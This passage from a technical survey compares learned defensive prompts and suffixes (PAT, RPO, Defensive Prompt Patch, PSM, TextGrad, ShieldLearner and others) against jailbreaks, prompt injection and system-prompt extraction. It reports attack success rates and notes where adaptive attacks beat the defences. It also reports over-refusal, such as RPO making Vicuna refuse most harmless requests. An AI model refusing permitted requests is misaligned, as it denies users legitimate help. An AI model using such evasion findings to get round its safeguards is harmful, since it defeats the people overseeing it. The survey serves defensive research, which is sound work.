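Mo and colleagues tested PAT on every pairing of training model and protected model among four open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B), and it reduced attack success in all of them. A string learned on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Strings worked best on the model that produced them and transferred better between the two Llama models than between other pairs. Mo and colleagues suggest this is because the Llama models have similar architectures and training data.

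For OpenAI's closed models, they learned one string on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The search can add up gradients from several models if they all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Zhou and colleagues instead used the suffix they had learned on Llama-2-7B alone.

| Defence, target model and benchmark | PAIR success without the string | PAIR success with it |
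| --- | --- | --- |
| PAT, GPT-3.5, AdvBench | 63% | 5% |
| PAT, GPT-4, AdvBench | 34% | 2% |
| RPO, GPT-3.5, JailbreakBench | 76% | 6% |
| RPO, GPT-4, JailbreakBench | 50% | 6% |
| RPO, GPT-3.5, HarmBench | 36.3% | 29.4% |
| RPO, GPT-4, HarmBench | 33.8% | 31.2% |

The same suffix removed most of PAIR's successes on GPT-4 in JailbreakBench but hardly any in the other benchmark. A team that saw only the JailbreakBench figures would expect far more protection than it might get on different requests.

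Transferred PAT strings also made models somewhat less useful. GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score fell from 8.39 to 8.06 and its MMLU score from 64.6 to 60.8, while GPT-4's scores fell by 0.55 and 1.5 points respectively. The drops were negligible on the models for which Mo and colleagues had learned strings directly. The benign loss protects ordinary answers on the training models, but the same string may affect another model differently.

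Zhou and colleagues think the strings transfer because they strengthen a tendency to refuse that most chat models already have. This would also explain why the suffix did so little against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna, which had little safety training. If so, a string should do little for a model with a weak tendency to refuse, even if the search runs on that model.

### What later comparisons found

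Xiong and colleagues in effect tested this prediction on Starling-7B, an open chat model they considered less well aligned than Llama-2. They used an RPO suffix that Zhou and colleagues had trained on Starling-7B itself and released with their code, so poor transfer can't explain the result. With the suffix, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 99% to 98%, GCG's fell from 100% to 78%, and the win rate fell from 92.11% to 87.44%.

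On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix did better but fell short of the original claims. Xiong and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 16.8%, though GCG still succeeded 19% of the time and ICA 42%. Zhou and colleagues had reported 0% for GCG on the same model, but their test left little room to show a benefit because GCG succeeded only 2% of the time without any defence, compared with 55% in Xiong and colleagues' test.

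In 2026, Obidov and colleagues compared PAT and RPO on five open models, using nine types of attack and 230 unseen prompts for each type. They also gave the models 500 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one from a student who had "bombed" a test and wanted help apologising to the professor. The table shows average attack success and the share of these harmless requests that the model answered properly.

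| Model | Attack success: no defence | PAT | RPO | Harmless requests answered: no defence | PAT | RPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.77% | 5.70% | 2.56% | 94.45% | 75.80% | 70.60% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.63% | 8.74% | 3.53% | 69.36% | 68.40% | 70.00% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.39% | 21.26% | 2.95% | 90.91% | 79.00% | 11.80% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.52% | 62.13% | 57.97% | 91.45% | 86.80% | 97.60% |
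| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.20% | 69.28% | 71.40% | 96.45% | 96.20% | 89.20% |

Neither string gave much protection to DeepSeek or OpenChat, the two models that were easiest to attack. This fits the Starling result and the idea that the strings strengthen an existing tendency. RPO's string stopped Vicuna from properly answering nearly nine in ten harmless requests, so its apparently very good result on that model is misleading. RPO's search doesn't penalise such failures because it has no term for ordinary answers.

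The results for hand-written jailbreaks support Zhou and colleagues' criticism of PAT. On Vicuna, PAT reduced the jailbreaks' success rate only from 79.79% to 77.39%, while RPO reduced it to 13.48%. On Llama-3-8B, the jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with PAT than without it.

Obidov and colleagues also measured much larger losses on MMLU than the original papers did. With PAT, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 50.21 to 38.11, whereas Mo and colleagues had reported a drop from 50.5 to 50.2. With RPO, Vicuna-13B's score fell to 26.00, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options.

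In both later comparisons, the team was promoting its own defence, which did best. Obidov and colleagues do not describe how they trained or obtained the PAT and RPO strings, and poorly trained strings would perform worse than the originals. Xiong and colleagues used published suffixes, so their Starling result is harder to dismiss, though it covers only two attacks. PAT did well on Vicuna-7B in Mo and colleagues' own test, so the later comparisons do not show that token strings always fail on weakly aligned models. But the published protection may not carry over to a team's own model.

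### Choices for a team training a string

The published strings are 15 and 20 tokens long, so they add very little to the cost of a request. When Mo and colleagues tried different lengths on Vicuna-7B, attack success fell towards zero as the string grew, but very long strings lowered the MMLU score. A team could start at about 15 tokens and add more only while the score on ordinary tasks doesn't fall.

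RPO uses a suffix and PAT a prefix, but the methods differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which position is better. The safest course is to train one string for each position, because a string trained as a prefix may not work as a suffix. Neighbouring pieces can merge into different tokens when the finished string is pasted in as text, so the team should also check that it splits back into the tokens found in the search.

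The choice of training attacks probably matters more. Using GCG alone takes less compute and needs no second language model, but PAT's results on hand-written jailbreaks suggest that a wider mix is worth the extra compute. Keeping at least one type of attack out of training would let the team test whether the string also blocks attacks it wasn't trained on. Even then, an attacker who knows about the defence can succeed more often than these tests suggest.

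The search should also include a loss on harmless prompts. Mo and colleagues found that lowering the weight on this loss, α, increased protection but made the model less useful. PAT's harmless prompts were search-engine questions, which are mostly easy to tell apart from harmful requests. This may be why PAT made Llama-3-8B worse at answering harmless requests that sound alarming. Adding such requests to the training data would target this problem.

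Finally, the team has to decide whether to penalise unnatural text. RPO and PAT do not, and their strings look like gibberish. Xiong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,781 for the RPO suffix and 57 for their own learned sentence. A penalty would add a third term to the loss:

α × L(ordinary answer) + (1 − α) × L(refusal) + λ × (−log p(d))

Here p(d) is the probability that a language model gives to the defence string itself, and λ sets how much natural wording counts. A larger λ rules out more strings, including some that may protect better. Zhou and colleagues left meaningful suffixes to future work, but thought such suffixes might stop the model from remarking on the suffix in its replies. Some operators block high-perplexity prompts to catch GCG attacks, and this filter could also block a gibberish defence string unless it runs before the operator adds the string.

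## Learning a readable sentence with token probabilities

Defensive Prompt Patch produces readable text without a penalty for unnatural wording. Its search starts from a human-written sentence and changes it only by swapping in synonyms, exchanging pieces between candidates and having GPT-4 reword them, so most candidates stay close to ordinary English. It chooses among the candidates using only log probabilities.

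### How the search works

Xiong and colleagues adapted the genetic algorithm in AutoDAN. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Here each candidate's total score is a weighted sum of its refusal score on a harmful request and its helpfulness score on a harmless question. The search has five steps:

1. A person writes a starting sentence, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times, keeping its meaning and length. The rewrites form the first population.
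2. The search scores every candidate on one harmful request and one harmless question. It keeps the best tenth unchanged and picks parents for the next generation by score.
3. It works out a score for individual words and replaces some words with synonyms. Steps 2 and 3 run five times.
4. It scores the candidates again and pairs up the best. Each pair has a 50% chance of exchanging pieces of text, and each resulting sentence has a 1% chance of going to GPT-4 for rewording.
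5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the search moves on to another request and question, starting from the population it has reached.

A word's score is the average total score of the candidates that contain it. Suppose two candidates containing "reply" score −300 and −320, and one containing "answer" scores −350. Then "reply" gets −310 and "answer" gets −350, so changing "answer" to "reply" looks promising. This is only a guess, because a word's score also depends on the other words in those candidates, but the next round of scoring tests it.

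The printed rule for choosing synonyms bases a word's chance of selection on its share of the summed word scores. Because all the scores are negative, the worse word, "answer", gets a 53% share and the better word, "reply", gets 47%. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to convert the scores to positive numbers first.

Synonym swaps probably explain some of the stilted wording in the results, such as "kindly furnish". A thesaurus lists "furnish" as a substitute for "give", but few people would use it with "response".

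Xiong and colleagues built the harmful half of their training data from 100 AdvBench requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of them. The harmless half is 100 questions and answers from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. Their formula for the refusal score includes a jailbreak prompt, but the dataset they describe contains plain harmful requests. The training may therefore have involved no jailbreaks, whereas RPO and PAT both train against attacks.

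The search works through these pairs one at a time, while RPO sums the loss over 25 requests at once. A sentence that did well on early pairs can therefore disappear as the population adapts to later ones. The published algorithm ends by picking the best candidate from the last population but doesn't specify which pairs to score the candidates on. A team using the method should score them all on one set of pairs kept out of the search.

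Xiong and colleagues ran the search on one data-centre processor, but they list the amount of computation it needs as a limitation. With their batch size of 64, the search scores candidates up to 38,400 times per pair, or 3.84 million times for 100 pairs, and the model must process both a refusal and an ordinary answer each time. They also found GPT-4's fees high and suggested using an open model for the rewriting.

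### How the weights change the winner

The total score is

α × log p(refusal | harmful request, d) + β × log p(ordinary answer | harmless question, d)

where *d* is the candidate sentence. Xiong and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 10 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and reversed them for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They considered Mistral less well aligned and wanted the search to favour protection more strongly.

The table applies both settings to two candidates with invented scores.

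| Candidate | Refusal score | Helpfulness score | Total with Llama-2 weights (1 and 10) | Total with Mistral weights (10 and 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | −20 | −30 | −320 | −230 |
| D | −8 | −33 | −338 | −113 |

Higher totals are better, so C is better with the Llama-2 weights and D is better with the Mistral weights. D scores 12 points higher than C on refusal and 3 points lower on helpfulness, so D has the higher total when 12α > 3β, or when α is more than a quarter of β.

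Each score is a sum over tokens, so longer replies affect it more, and a weight of 10 on helpfulness doesn't make ordinary answers exactly ten times as important. If a candidate lowers the log probability of every token by 0.05, the score of a 200-token answer falls by 10, while that of a 20-token refusal falls by 1. Averaging over tokens would make the weights easier to interpret.

The paper reports no results for other weights on either model. A team would have to try several weights to learn how much usefulness the model loses for each gain in protection.

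### Scores without gradients

Xiong and colleagues' search needs only token probabilities from the protected model, although they call the method gradient-based. The search uses GPT-4 only to rewrite sentences, so text-only access to GPT-4 is enough.

The chosen text can come from a model other than the protected one. The refusals in the training data came from Llama-2, so the search for Mistral measured how likely Mistral was to repeat Llama-2's refusals. If Mistral normally refuses in different words, a sentence that makes it refuse in its own style may score worse than one that makes it imitate Llama-2.

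The search is simpler to run without gradients because it doesn't need the extra memory for calculating them. A provider could also let customers run the search without giving them the model's weights, by returning a single total for each text they submit.

Customers of closed models gain little from this, because the commercial APIs that returned log probabilities in late 2026 did not give score access. Even if they had, running millions of scorings through a paid service could be expensive.

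### Results on Llama-2 and Mistral

Xiong and colleagues tested six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, ICA and Base64, which encodes the request in a different character format. They prepared the attacks against the undefended models and then added the learned sentence after each prompt. Most of the attacks used 100 AdvBench requests, but PAIR and TAP used 50.

| Model | Defence | Average attack success | Win rate |
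| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| | Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.8% | 83.0% |
| | Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 64.8% |
| | Goal Prioritization | 10.0% | 34.3% |
| | RPO | 16.8% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| | Defensive Prompt Patch | 2.0% | 75.1% |
| | Goal Prioritization | 22.2% | 56.6% |
| | Self-Reminder | 48.2% | 88.8% |
| | Default system prompt | 52.7% | 85.0% |

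On Mistral, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time with the learned sentence, while attacks on the hand-written defences succeeded far more often on average. These figures are for attackers who don't adapt to the defence. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate against the learned sentence was 15.9% on Llama-2 and 46.9% on Mistral, over slightly different sets of attacks.

On Llama-2, the learned sentence has a lower average attack success rate than the hand-written reminder only because of ICA, which never succeeded against the learned sentence but succeeded 29% of the time against the reminder. The other five attacks succeeded more often on average against the learned sentence (4.6%) than against the reminder (1.8%). The win rate is a stronger argument for the learned sentence, because it was 18 points higher than with the reminder.

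Reply length may explain part of the learned sentence's small gain in win rate over no defence on Llama-2. The judge tended to rate longer replies higher. When Xiong and colleagues increased the reply length from 300 to 1,000, the undefended model's win rate rose from 70.8% to 81.4%. The learned sentence includes a request for "a thorough response", which may lengthen replies.

These tests also ran without Llama-2's default system prompt. With that prompt in place, the undefended model's win rate was 64.4%, and GCG succeeded 36% of the time instead of 55%. Most products have a system prompt, and adding the learned sentence to one could have a smaller effect.

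On Mistral, the learned sentence lowered the win rate by 15 points. Xiong and colleagues still called the effect on usefulness "negligible" in 2024 and again in the abstract of the 2025 conference version. In the body of the 2024 paper, they acknowledged the loss and concluded that protecting Mistral reduces its usefulness more than protecting Llama-2 does. The weights used in the searches could also explain the difference, because the search for Mistral weighted refusals ten times as heavily as ordinary answers and the search for Llama-2 did the opposite. Running both searches with the same weights would help separate the two explanations.

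Xiong and colleagues also tested a soft prompt, the learned safety prompt of Zheng and colleagues, on Mistral. It kept the win rate at 85.1%, but 28.3% of attacks succeeded. A team that cared most about ordinary answers might prefer that result, or might get something similar from Defensive Prompt Patch by changing the weights.

The training and test requests both came from AdvBench, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them separate, so some of the protection may not carry over to new requests. A further test with jailbreaks from JailbreakBench addresses this for Mistral, where the learned sentence cut their success rate from 41% to 1%. The hand-written Goal Prioritization prompt did equally well. None of these jailbreaks worked on Llama-2 even without a defence, so the test can't show whether the learned sentence protects that model.

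### Starting sentences and position

Xiong and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2 from three starting points for suffixes and three for prefixes, then tested the six resulting defences against GCG.

| Run | Suffix: win rate | Suffix: GCG success | Prefix: win rate | Prefix: GCG success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.0% | 4% | 72.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 5% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 8% | 69.3% | 16% |
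| Average | 76.1% | 6% | 73.1% | 13% |

The main results for Llama-2 use the first of the three suffixes, which had the best win rate. On average, the three suffixes lowered the win rate by about five points compared with no defence, so a team running the search once shouldn't expect the small win-rate gain in the main results. Protection varied less between suffixes than win rate did, both against GCG and over all six attacks.

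Xiong and colleagues ran the search only once per starting sentence, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the sentence and how much from random choices in the search. They warn that an ineffective starting sentence leads to a weaker defence. They didn't test the starting sentences on their own, so the results don't show how much protection the search added.

The third suffix begins "Remember, you must stay alert, Llama-2", much like the baseline reminder, which begins "Remember, you should be a responsible Llama-2". This similarity hints that the search may have started from that reminder. If it did, the search lowered the average attack success rate from 6.3% to 2.5% and raised the win rate from 64.8% to 70.7%. This would be a useful improvement, but much smaller than the one over no defence.

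The evidence for putting the sentence at the end is strongest for adaptive attacks. An adaptive GCG attack succeeded 12% to 19% of the time against the suffixes and 54% to 59% against the prefixes. The difference in win rate is less convincing, because one prefix scored higher than two of the suffixes. The ordinary GCG results are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives 5% and 8% for the second and third suffixes in one table and 6% and 4% in another.

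GCG normally adds its string to the end of the request, so a defensive suffix comes after the attack, immediately before the model's reply. This may be why suffixes did better here, and an attack that places its text elsewhere might give a different result.

### Later tests

In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently tested the released sentences on three open models with 196 harmful requests, and partly confirmed the results. They used the Llama-2 sentence on Llama-2-7B-Chat and transferred the Mistral sentence to Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They used a language model trained for the task, rather than phrase matching, to judge whether each reply was harmful. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate without a defence, then with the sentence.

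| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 27.6% → 3.6% | 84.2% → 0.5% | 84.2% → 18.4% |
| AmpleGCG | 88.3% → 1.5% | 96.4% → 0.5% | 97.4% → 12.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 51.0% → 26.0% | 80.1% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 7.7% |
| ArrAttack | 93.9% → 46.9% | 98.5% → 6.6% | 99.0% → 36.2% |

The sentences worked well against AutoDAN and against AmpleGCG, which generates token strings like those of GCG. Llama-2's sentence was much weaker against ReNeLLM and ArrAttack, which reword the request. ArrAttack is the team's own method and could try up to 200 prompts for each request on Llama-2. ArrAttack's success rate on Llama-2 changed considerably, to 33.2%, when GPT-4 judged the replies instead, but both rates are far above the 3.8% average in the original test.

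The Mistral sentence protected Vicuna better than the Llama-2 sentence protected the model it was learned on. It did far better on Vicuna than the token strings from RPO and PAT, both of which let AutoDAN succeed 66.3% of the time. The search weights may have contributed, since those used for Mistral strongly favoured refusals. But Li and colleagues did not measure usefulness, so the sentence could also have made Vicuna refuse many ordinary requests. Obidov and colleagues found that RPO's string had that effect on Vicuna-13B.

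All four models in these tests date from 2023, and published comparisons on newer models mostly cover other defences. *SoK* reports average attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, across nine attacks, of 6.2% for Goal Prioritization, 6.4% for Self-Reminder and 10.0% for RPO. A hand-written reminder can therefore compete with a learned string on a more recent model, so a team considering Defensive Prompt Patch has reason to test such a reminder before running a search.

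Evidence from commercial models comes from methods that don't need token probabilities. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested one on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In this method, a second language model writes the defensive prompts and revises them based on scores for the protected model's written replies.

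## Learning from the model's written replies alone

Several methods guide the search with a judge's grades of the protected model's written replies instead of log probabilities.

### The loop

Most of these methods repeat five steps:

1. A language model, the optimiser, writes a few candidate defensive texts.
2. The search adds each candidate to the prompt and sends the protected model a set of attacks and a set of ordinary requests.
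3. The judge grades every reply for whether the attack worked or the ordinary answer is still good.
4. The optimiser reads the grades, and in some methods a written criticism of the failures, and revises the text.
5. The search keeps the best candidates and starts again, until it reaches a target or runs out of budget.

The genetic search in Defensive Prompt Patch changes words without using an explanation of why a candidate prompt failed. A critic can provide that explanation in writing. Suppose a candidate blocks most jailbreaks but also makes the model refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The critic can point out that the prompt leads the model to treat "kill" as a sign of harm, and the optimiser can add an exception. The diagnosis may be wrong, so the optimiser still has to test the new prompt in the next round.

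### Keeping a system prompt secret

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM* (Prompt Sensitivity Minimization), use this loop to protect the contents of the system prompt instead. Operators often put confidential business rules there, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat them. PSM learns a short suffix for the end of the system prompt that makes this harder.

For this goal the search can grade attacks by counting words. It finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the system prompt and the reply, even if other words come between them, and divides the number of words in that series by the number in the system prompt. If the system prompt is "Answer only questions about our bank accounts" and the reply is "I answer questions about bank accounts", five of the seven words match and the leak is 0.71.

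Each candidate faces 50 extraction attempts. Scoring it by its worst leak alone would hide progress, because a suffix that leaks 0.9 to one attack would score the same as one that leaks 0.9 to all 50. Jawad and Brunel instead combine the leaks r₁ to r₅₀ into

L = (1/10) × ln(exp(10r₁) + exp(10r₂) + … + exp(10r₅₀))

The worst leak still affects the score most, but the others now count too. A suffix that leaks 0.9 to every attack scores 1.29, while one that leaks 0.9 to a single attack and 0.1 to the rest scores 0.90.

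To measure usefulness, U, they compare the model's answers to ordinary questions with reference answers from GPT-4o, both with and without the suffix. The search then minimises

L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

A suffix with a usefulness of 0.88 gets a penalty of 2. L can only range from 0.39 to 1.39, so this suffix ranks below any that reaches 0.9.

In each round, GPT-4o-mini writes five candidate suffixes, using a prompt that lists the ten best so far with their scores. Ten rounds require 2,500 replies to attacks, plus the answers to ordinary questions. The search can stop early if L falls below 0.65 and U is at least 0.9. The limit on L is fairly loose, since a suffix would meet it if one attack recovered 64% of the system prompt's words and the others recovered nothing.

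The table shows how often 59 extraction prompts succeeded against 30 application-style system prompts. The search did not use these attacks, and a language model judged whether each reply revealed the meaning of the system prompt.

| Model | No defence | Fixed instruction not to reveal the prompt | Learned suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
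| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

The test uses different attacks and a different measure from the search, which makes the result more convincing. The change of measure mattered for GPT-5-mini. Without a defence, it repeated its system prompt nearly word for word only 2% of the time, but it paraphrased the prompt so often that the judge counted 42% of attacks as successful. PSM also labels the system prompt and the suffix as separate parts, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the labels. On a second set of simpler system prompts, the fixed instruction did almost as well as the suffix on GPT-4o-mini, with 4% of attacks succeeding compared with none for the suffix.

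The evidence on usefulness is weaker. Jawad and Brunel report that the models kept between 99.7% and 114.8% of their usefulness, but the search had to satisfy this same measure, and the measure averages ratios. Suppose the suffix raises one answer's similarity to the reference from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers another's from 0.9 to 0.6. The ratios are 200% and 67%, which average 133%, although total similarity has fallen.

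### Two failures with TextGrad

Chen and colleagues tried the loop against prompt injection, as a baseline to compare with DefensiveTokens. They used TextGrad, a general framework that uses a language model's written criticism in place of a gradient. GPT-4o gave the feedback over 150 steps of eight examples each, and about half the examples contained an injection. A reply scored −1 if it followed the injection, 1 if it didn't and was better than the undefended model's reply, and 0 otherwise.

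The table shows results before and after adding the learned prompt. AlpacaFarm is the benchmark that contains the marathon example, and SEP is a set of 9,100 tasks, each with its own injected question.

| Model | AlpacaFarm: attack success | AlpacaFarm: win rate | SEP: attack success | SEP: win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% → 0% | 26.5% → 22.9% | 79.1% → 3.5% | 50.0% → 1.1% |
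| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% → 15.9% | 29.1% → 20.9% | 71.4% → 22.1% | 54.7% → 36.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% → 97.1% | 30.7% → 28.0% | 80.8% → 80.6% | 50.5% → 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% → 97.6% | 32.7% → 13.8% | 87.1% → 90.2% | 54.1% → 36.1% |

On Llama-3-8B, the search looked successful by attack success alone, but the SEP win rate was only 1.1%. This rate compares the model with undefended Llama-3-8B, which scores 50.0% by definition, so the judge almost always preferred the model without the prompt.

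The AlpacaFarm win rate fell by less than four points, so checking it wouldn't have revealed this. The drop was probably small because only 208 of the 805 AlpacaFarm tasks include separate data for the model to work on, while every SEP task does. A prompt that made the model avoid the data would ruin its SEP answers but leave most AlpacaFarm answers unaffected. The reward may have encouraged such a prompt, because a useless reply earns 0, the same as a reply slightly worse than the original.

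During the search, the failure on Qwen2.5-7B would show up as a prompt that keeps changing while the reward on attacked examples stays near −1. If 93% of injections succeed, about three-quarters of batches with four attacked examples contain no blocked injection. The critic then has no example of a successful defence to learn from, and the scores are little help in choosing between revisions.

The rise on Qwen is about nine more successful attacks out of 208, which could partly be chance. The rise on Falcon3-7B is about 26. GPT-4o also judged the SEP attacks, so a change of judge can't explain why the Falcon and Qwen prompts failed on SEP too.

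The limit may be how much a prompt's wording can protect these models. A hand-written reminder to ignore instructions in the data left attack success on Qwen at 94.7%, while DefensiveTokens reduced it to 1.0%. A team can at least avoid ending up worse off by including an empty prompt among the candidates and returning it if nothing scores better. It should also penalise a much worse answer more than a slightly worse one.

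### Rules that accumulate

PSM and TextGrad finish before the defence goes into service. Other methods store written lessons and can add to them as new attacks appear.

*ShieldLearner* (Ni, Wang and Wang, 2025) stores a catalogue of attack patterns, each with a type, an explanation and an example, and a list of heuristics for analysing a request, such as looking first at what the user intends. When a request arrives, the system retrieves up to five similar patterns, and a language model uses them with the heuristics to decide whether the request is an attack. The stored text therefore filters requests and does not steer the model's answer.

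If the model misses an attack in training, it adds a heuristic or modifies an existing one, then analyses the same attack again. It keeps the change only if it now catches the attack. The printed algorithm reverses this condition and keeps changes when the model still judges the attack safe, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the description in the text.

Ni and colleagues tested the system on 483 attacks with well-hidden intent and 210 harmless prompts. On GPT-4o, attack success fell from 84.5% to 11.8% and false alarms fell from 18.1% to 11.6%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, attack success fell from 89.4% to 28.2%, and false alarms barely changed. They also report that none of five standard attacks succeeded, but the system blocked nearly all of them even without its patterns and learned heuristics.

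More training made the heuristics stricter. As the number of training attacks rose from 10 to 100, attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 58.9% to 26.7%, but false alarms rose from 20.5% to 30.5%. The rule for accepting changes could cause the extra false alarms, because it tests whether a new heuristic catches the missed attack but not whether harmless requests still pass. Ni and colleagues added 300 harmless prompts to the training data for the pattern catalogue to counter this problem. A team could also rerun a fixed set of harmless requests before accepting each change.

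*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that starts with an empty store of rules and adds to it while the system is in use. Each rule has a label, a description of a disguise (such as nested role-play) and a restriction to apply when a request uses that disguise. Rules leave out the harmful topic, so one rule can cover many requests. For each request, the model identifies the disguise, retrieves up to two rules, and decides whether to refuse, answer within limits or answer normally. A judge then grades the reply for harm from 1 to 10, and a grade of 7 or more leads to a new rule.

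This design has two weaknesses. The system returns the reply even when the judge finds it harmful, so the first attack of each kind gets through. The system also writes no rule if the model labels a request harmless, whatever the judge finds, so an attack that the model mistakes for a harmless request can succeed repeatedly.

In the tests, ReNeLLM's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash fell from 28.5% to 0.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, fell from 58.0% to 1.9%. Most of the improvement came after the first 20 prompts. But Hu and Hooi sent one type of attack at a time, so a rule from the first batch applied to everything that followed. Real traffic would be a harder test because it mixes a few attacks of many types with ordinary requests.

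The method needs 3.07 model calls per request and takes 43% longer than answering directly. Both figures may be too low, because the published algorithm has the judge grade every reply, which would add a fourth call to the three that Hu and Hooi count.

The store can also grow without limit. Hu and Hooi discard duplicates and allow four rules per label, but new disguises create new labels, and the system has no way to remove outdated rules. They report that refusals of harmless requests did not increase as the store grew. But selecting the right rules matters, because the model often failed to refuse attacks when they put every stored rule into the prompt.

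### Models that rewrite or write the prompt

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence against attackers who keep adjusting a prompt after each refusal. A small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the protected model. The small model first learns to turn a disguised harmful request back into the plain one, which the protected model is more likely to refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that lead the protected model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

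The rewriter continues to train while in use. If a reply contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and updates the rewriter to make that refusal more reliable. The update needs gradients only through the rewriter's own weights, so text-only access to the protected model is enough.

An attacker who sends many similar prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part at right angles to them, and shrink the first part to 1% of its size. If recent updates point along the first axis, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0.03, 4). Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 rose by 10.9 percentage points.

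When PAIR was run against the defended models, its success rate on Llama-3-70B fell from 98% to 61% with a fixed rewriter and to 31% with one that kept learning. On GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 69% to 43% and 30%, respectively.

Learning from refusals is risky. If the protected model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the system treats the question as an attack and reinforces the mistake. Retraining on known harmless prompts reduces this risk. An attack that succeeds without triggering a refusal phrase produces no update. Learning from live traffic also gives outsiders a chance to manipulate the feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) reports that prompt optimisers based on language models are far more sensitive to manipulated feedback than to corrupted queries alone.

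In EvoDefense, Li and colleagues use a guard model to write a separate defensive prompt for each suspicious request. The prompt summarises the task, lists its risky elements and gives the protected model instructions for responding. The guard can revise a prompt that scores badly, and it also trains on the scored prompts.

EvoDefense lowered the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up its own jailbreak strategies, from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. But Li and colleagues froze the guard during testing and allowed only one round per request in their main comparison, so that comparison measures the effect of the guard's earlier training and can't show whether revising a prompt helps.

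A person can read every prompt these two systems produce, but what the systems have learned is in the weights of the rewriter or guard, so reading the prompts won't show how either system will treat the next request. With ShieldLearner, by contrast, a reviewer can read the stored rules and delete a bad one.

### Noise and the choice of judge

Picking the best of many candidate prompts makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a search tries 50 candidates on 100 attacks each, and every candidate truly leads to refusals 90% of the time. By luck alone, the best will probably score about 96%, so the reported attack success rate would be 4% when the true rate is 10%. Testing the winner on new attacks removes this error.

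New attacks won't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. If a judge counts any reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, the search will favour texts that make the model apologise, even if it then answers the harmful request. Using a different judge for the final test can reveal this. Hu and Hooi used the protected system's own model as the judge during learning and GPT-4o-mini for the evaluation, but both followed the same grading instructions and could share some errors.

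Kaška's 2026 student project, *Evolving Robust Defenses*, shows the difficulty. It used genetic programming to evolve a rule for inserting special characters into users' prompts, which is meant to break up the structure of a jailbreak. Kaška chose a model to score the replies by comparing several candidates with human ratings of 1,104 replies, but used the same model as judge in both the search and the final test. Across 33 open models and 22 attacks, the average harm score fell from 6.65 to 4.49 out of 10, and the share of highly compliant replies fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The rate of normal answers to harmless prompts stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the rate without the defence. Kaška did not test attackers who know the rule.

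### Costs and benefits for a team

The strongest argument for this approach is still that it works on closed models, including those that reason before they answer. If the search produces readable text, staff can also edit it, which they couldn't usefully do with a token string from Robust Prompt Optimization.

The methods differ in what they leave the team to maintain and what each request costs afterwards.

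| Method | What it learns | What guides the learning | Added work per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSM | A suffix | Word overlap and similarity to reference answers | Reading a short suffix |
| TextGrad baseline | A written prompt | GPT-4o's feedback | Reading the prompt |
| ShieldLearner | Patterns and heuristics | Whether the model catches known attacks | Retrieving patterns and analysing the request |
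| Hu and Hooi | Written rules | A judge running on the system's own model | About two extra model calls |
| Kaneko and colleagues | A rewriter's weights | Similarity to set replies, then refusal phrases in use | Rewriting, with regular training |
| EvoDefense | A guard model's weights | Scores from DeepSeek-V3.1 | A safety check, plus the guard and scorer for suspicious requests |

For a product with heavy traffic, a fixed text will usually be cheaper, even if the search takes thousands of queries. A growing store of rules is better when new kinds of attack appear often and someone has time to review them. In either case, the first candidates should include a hand-written sentence. The team should also budget for another search when the provider replaces the model, because Jawad and Brunel leave open whether a suffix learned on one model works on another.

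## Learning vectors instead of words

A team that has a model's weights can train a defence made of vectors instead of words. It inserts the vectors among the token embeddings and adjusts their numbers directly. Researchers call this prompt tuning when the model's own weights stay fixed. Vectors can change by a small amount at every training step, so prompt tuning avoids the rough estimates that Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) needs for swapping whole tokens.

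### What a safety prompt does inside a model

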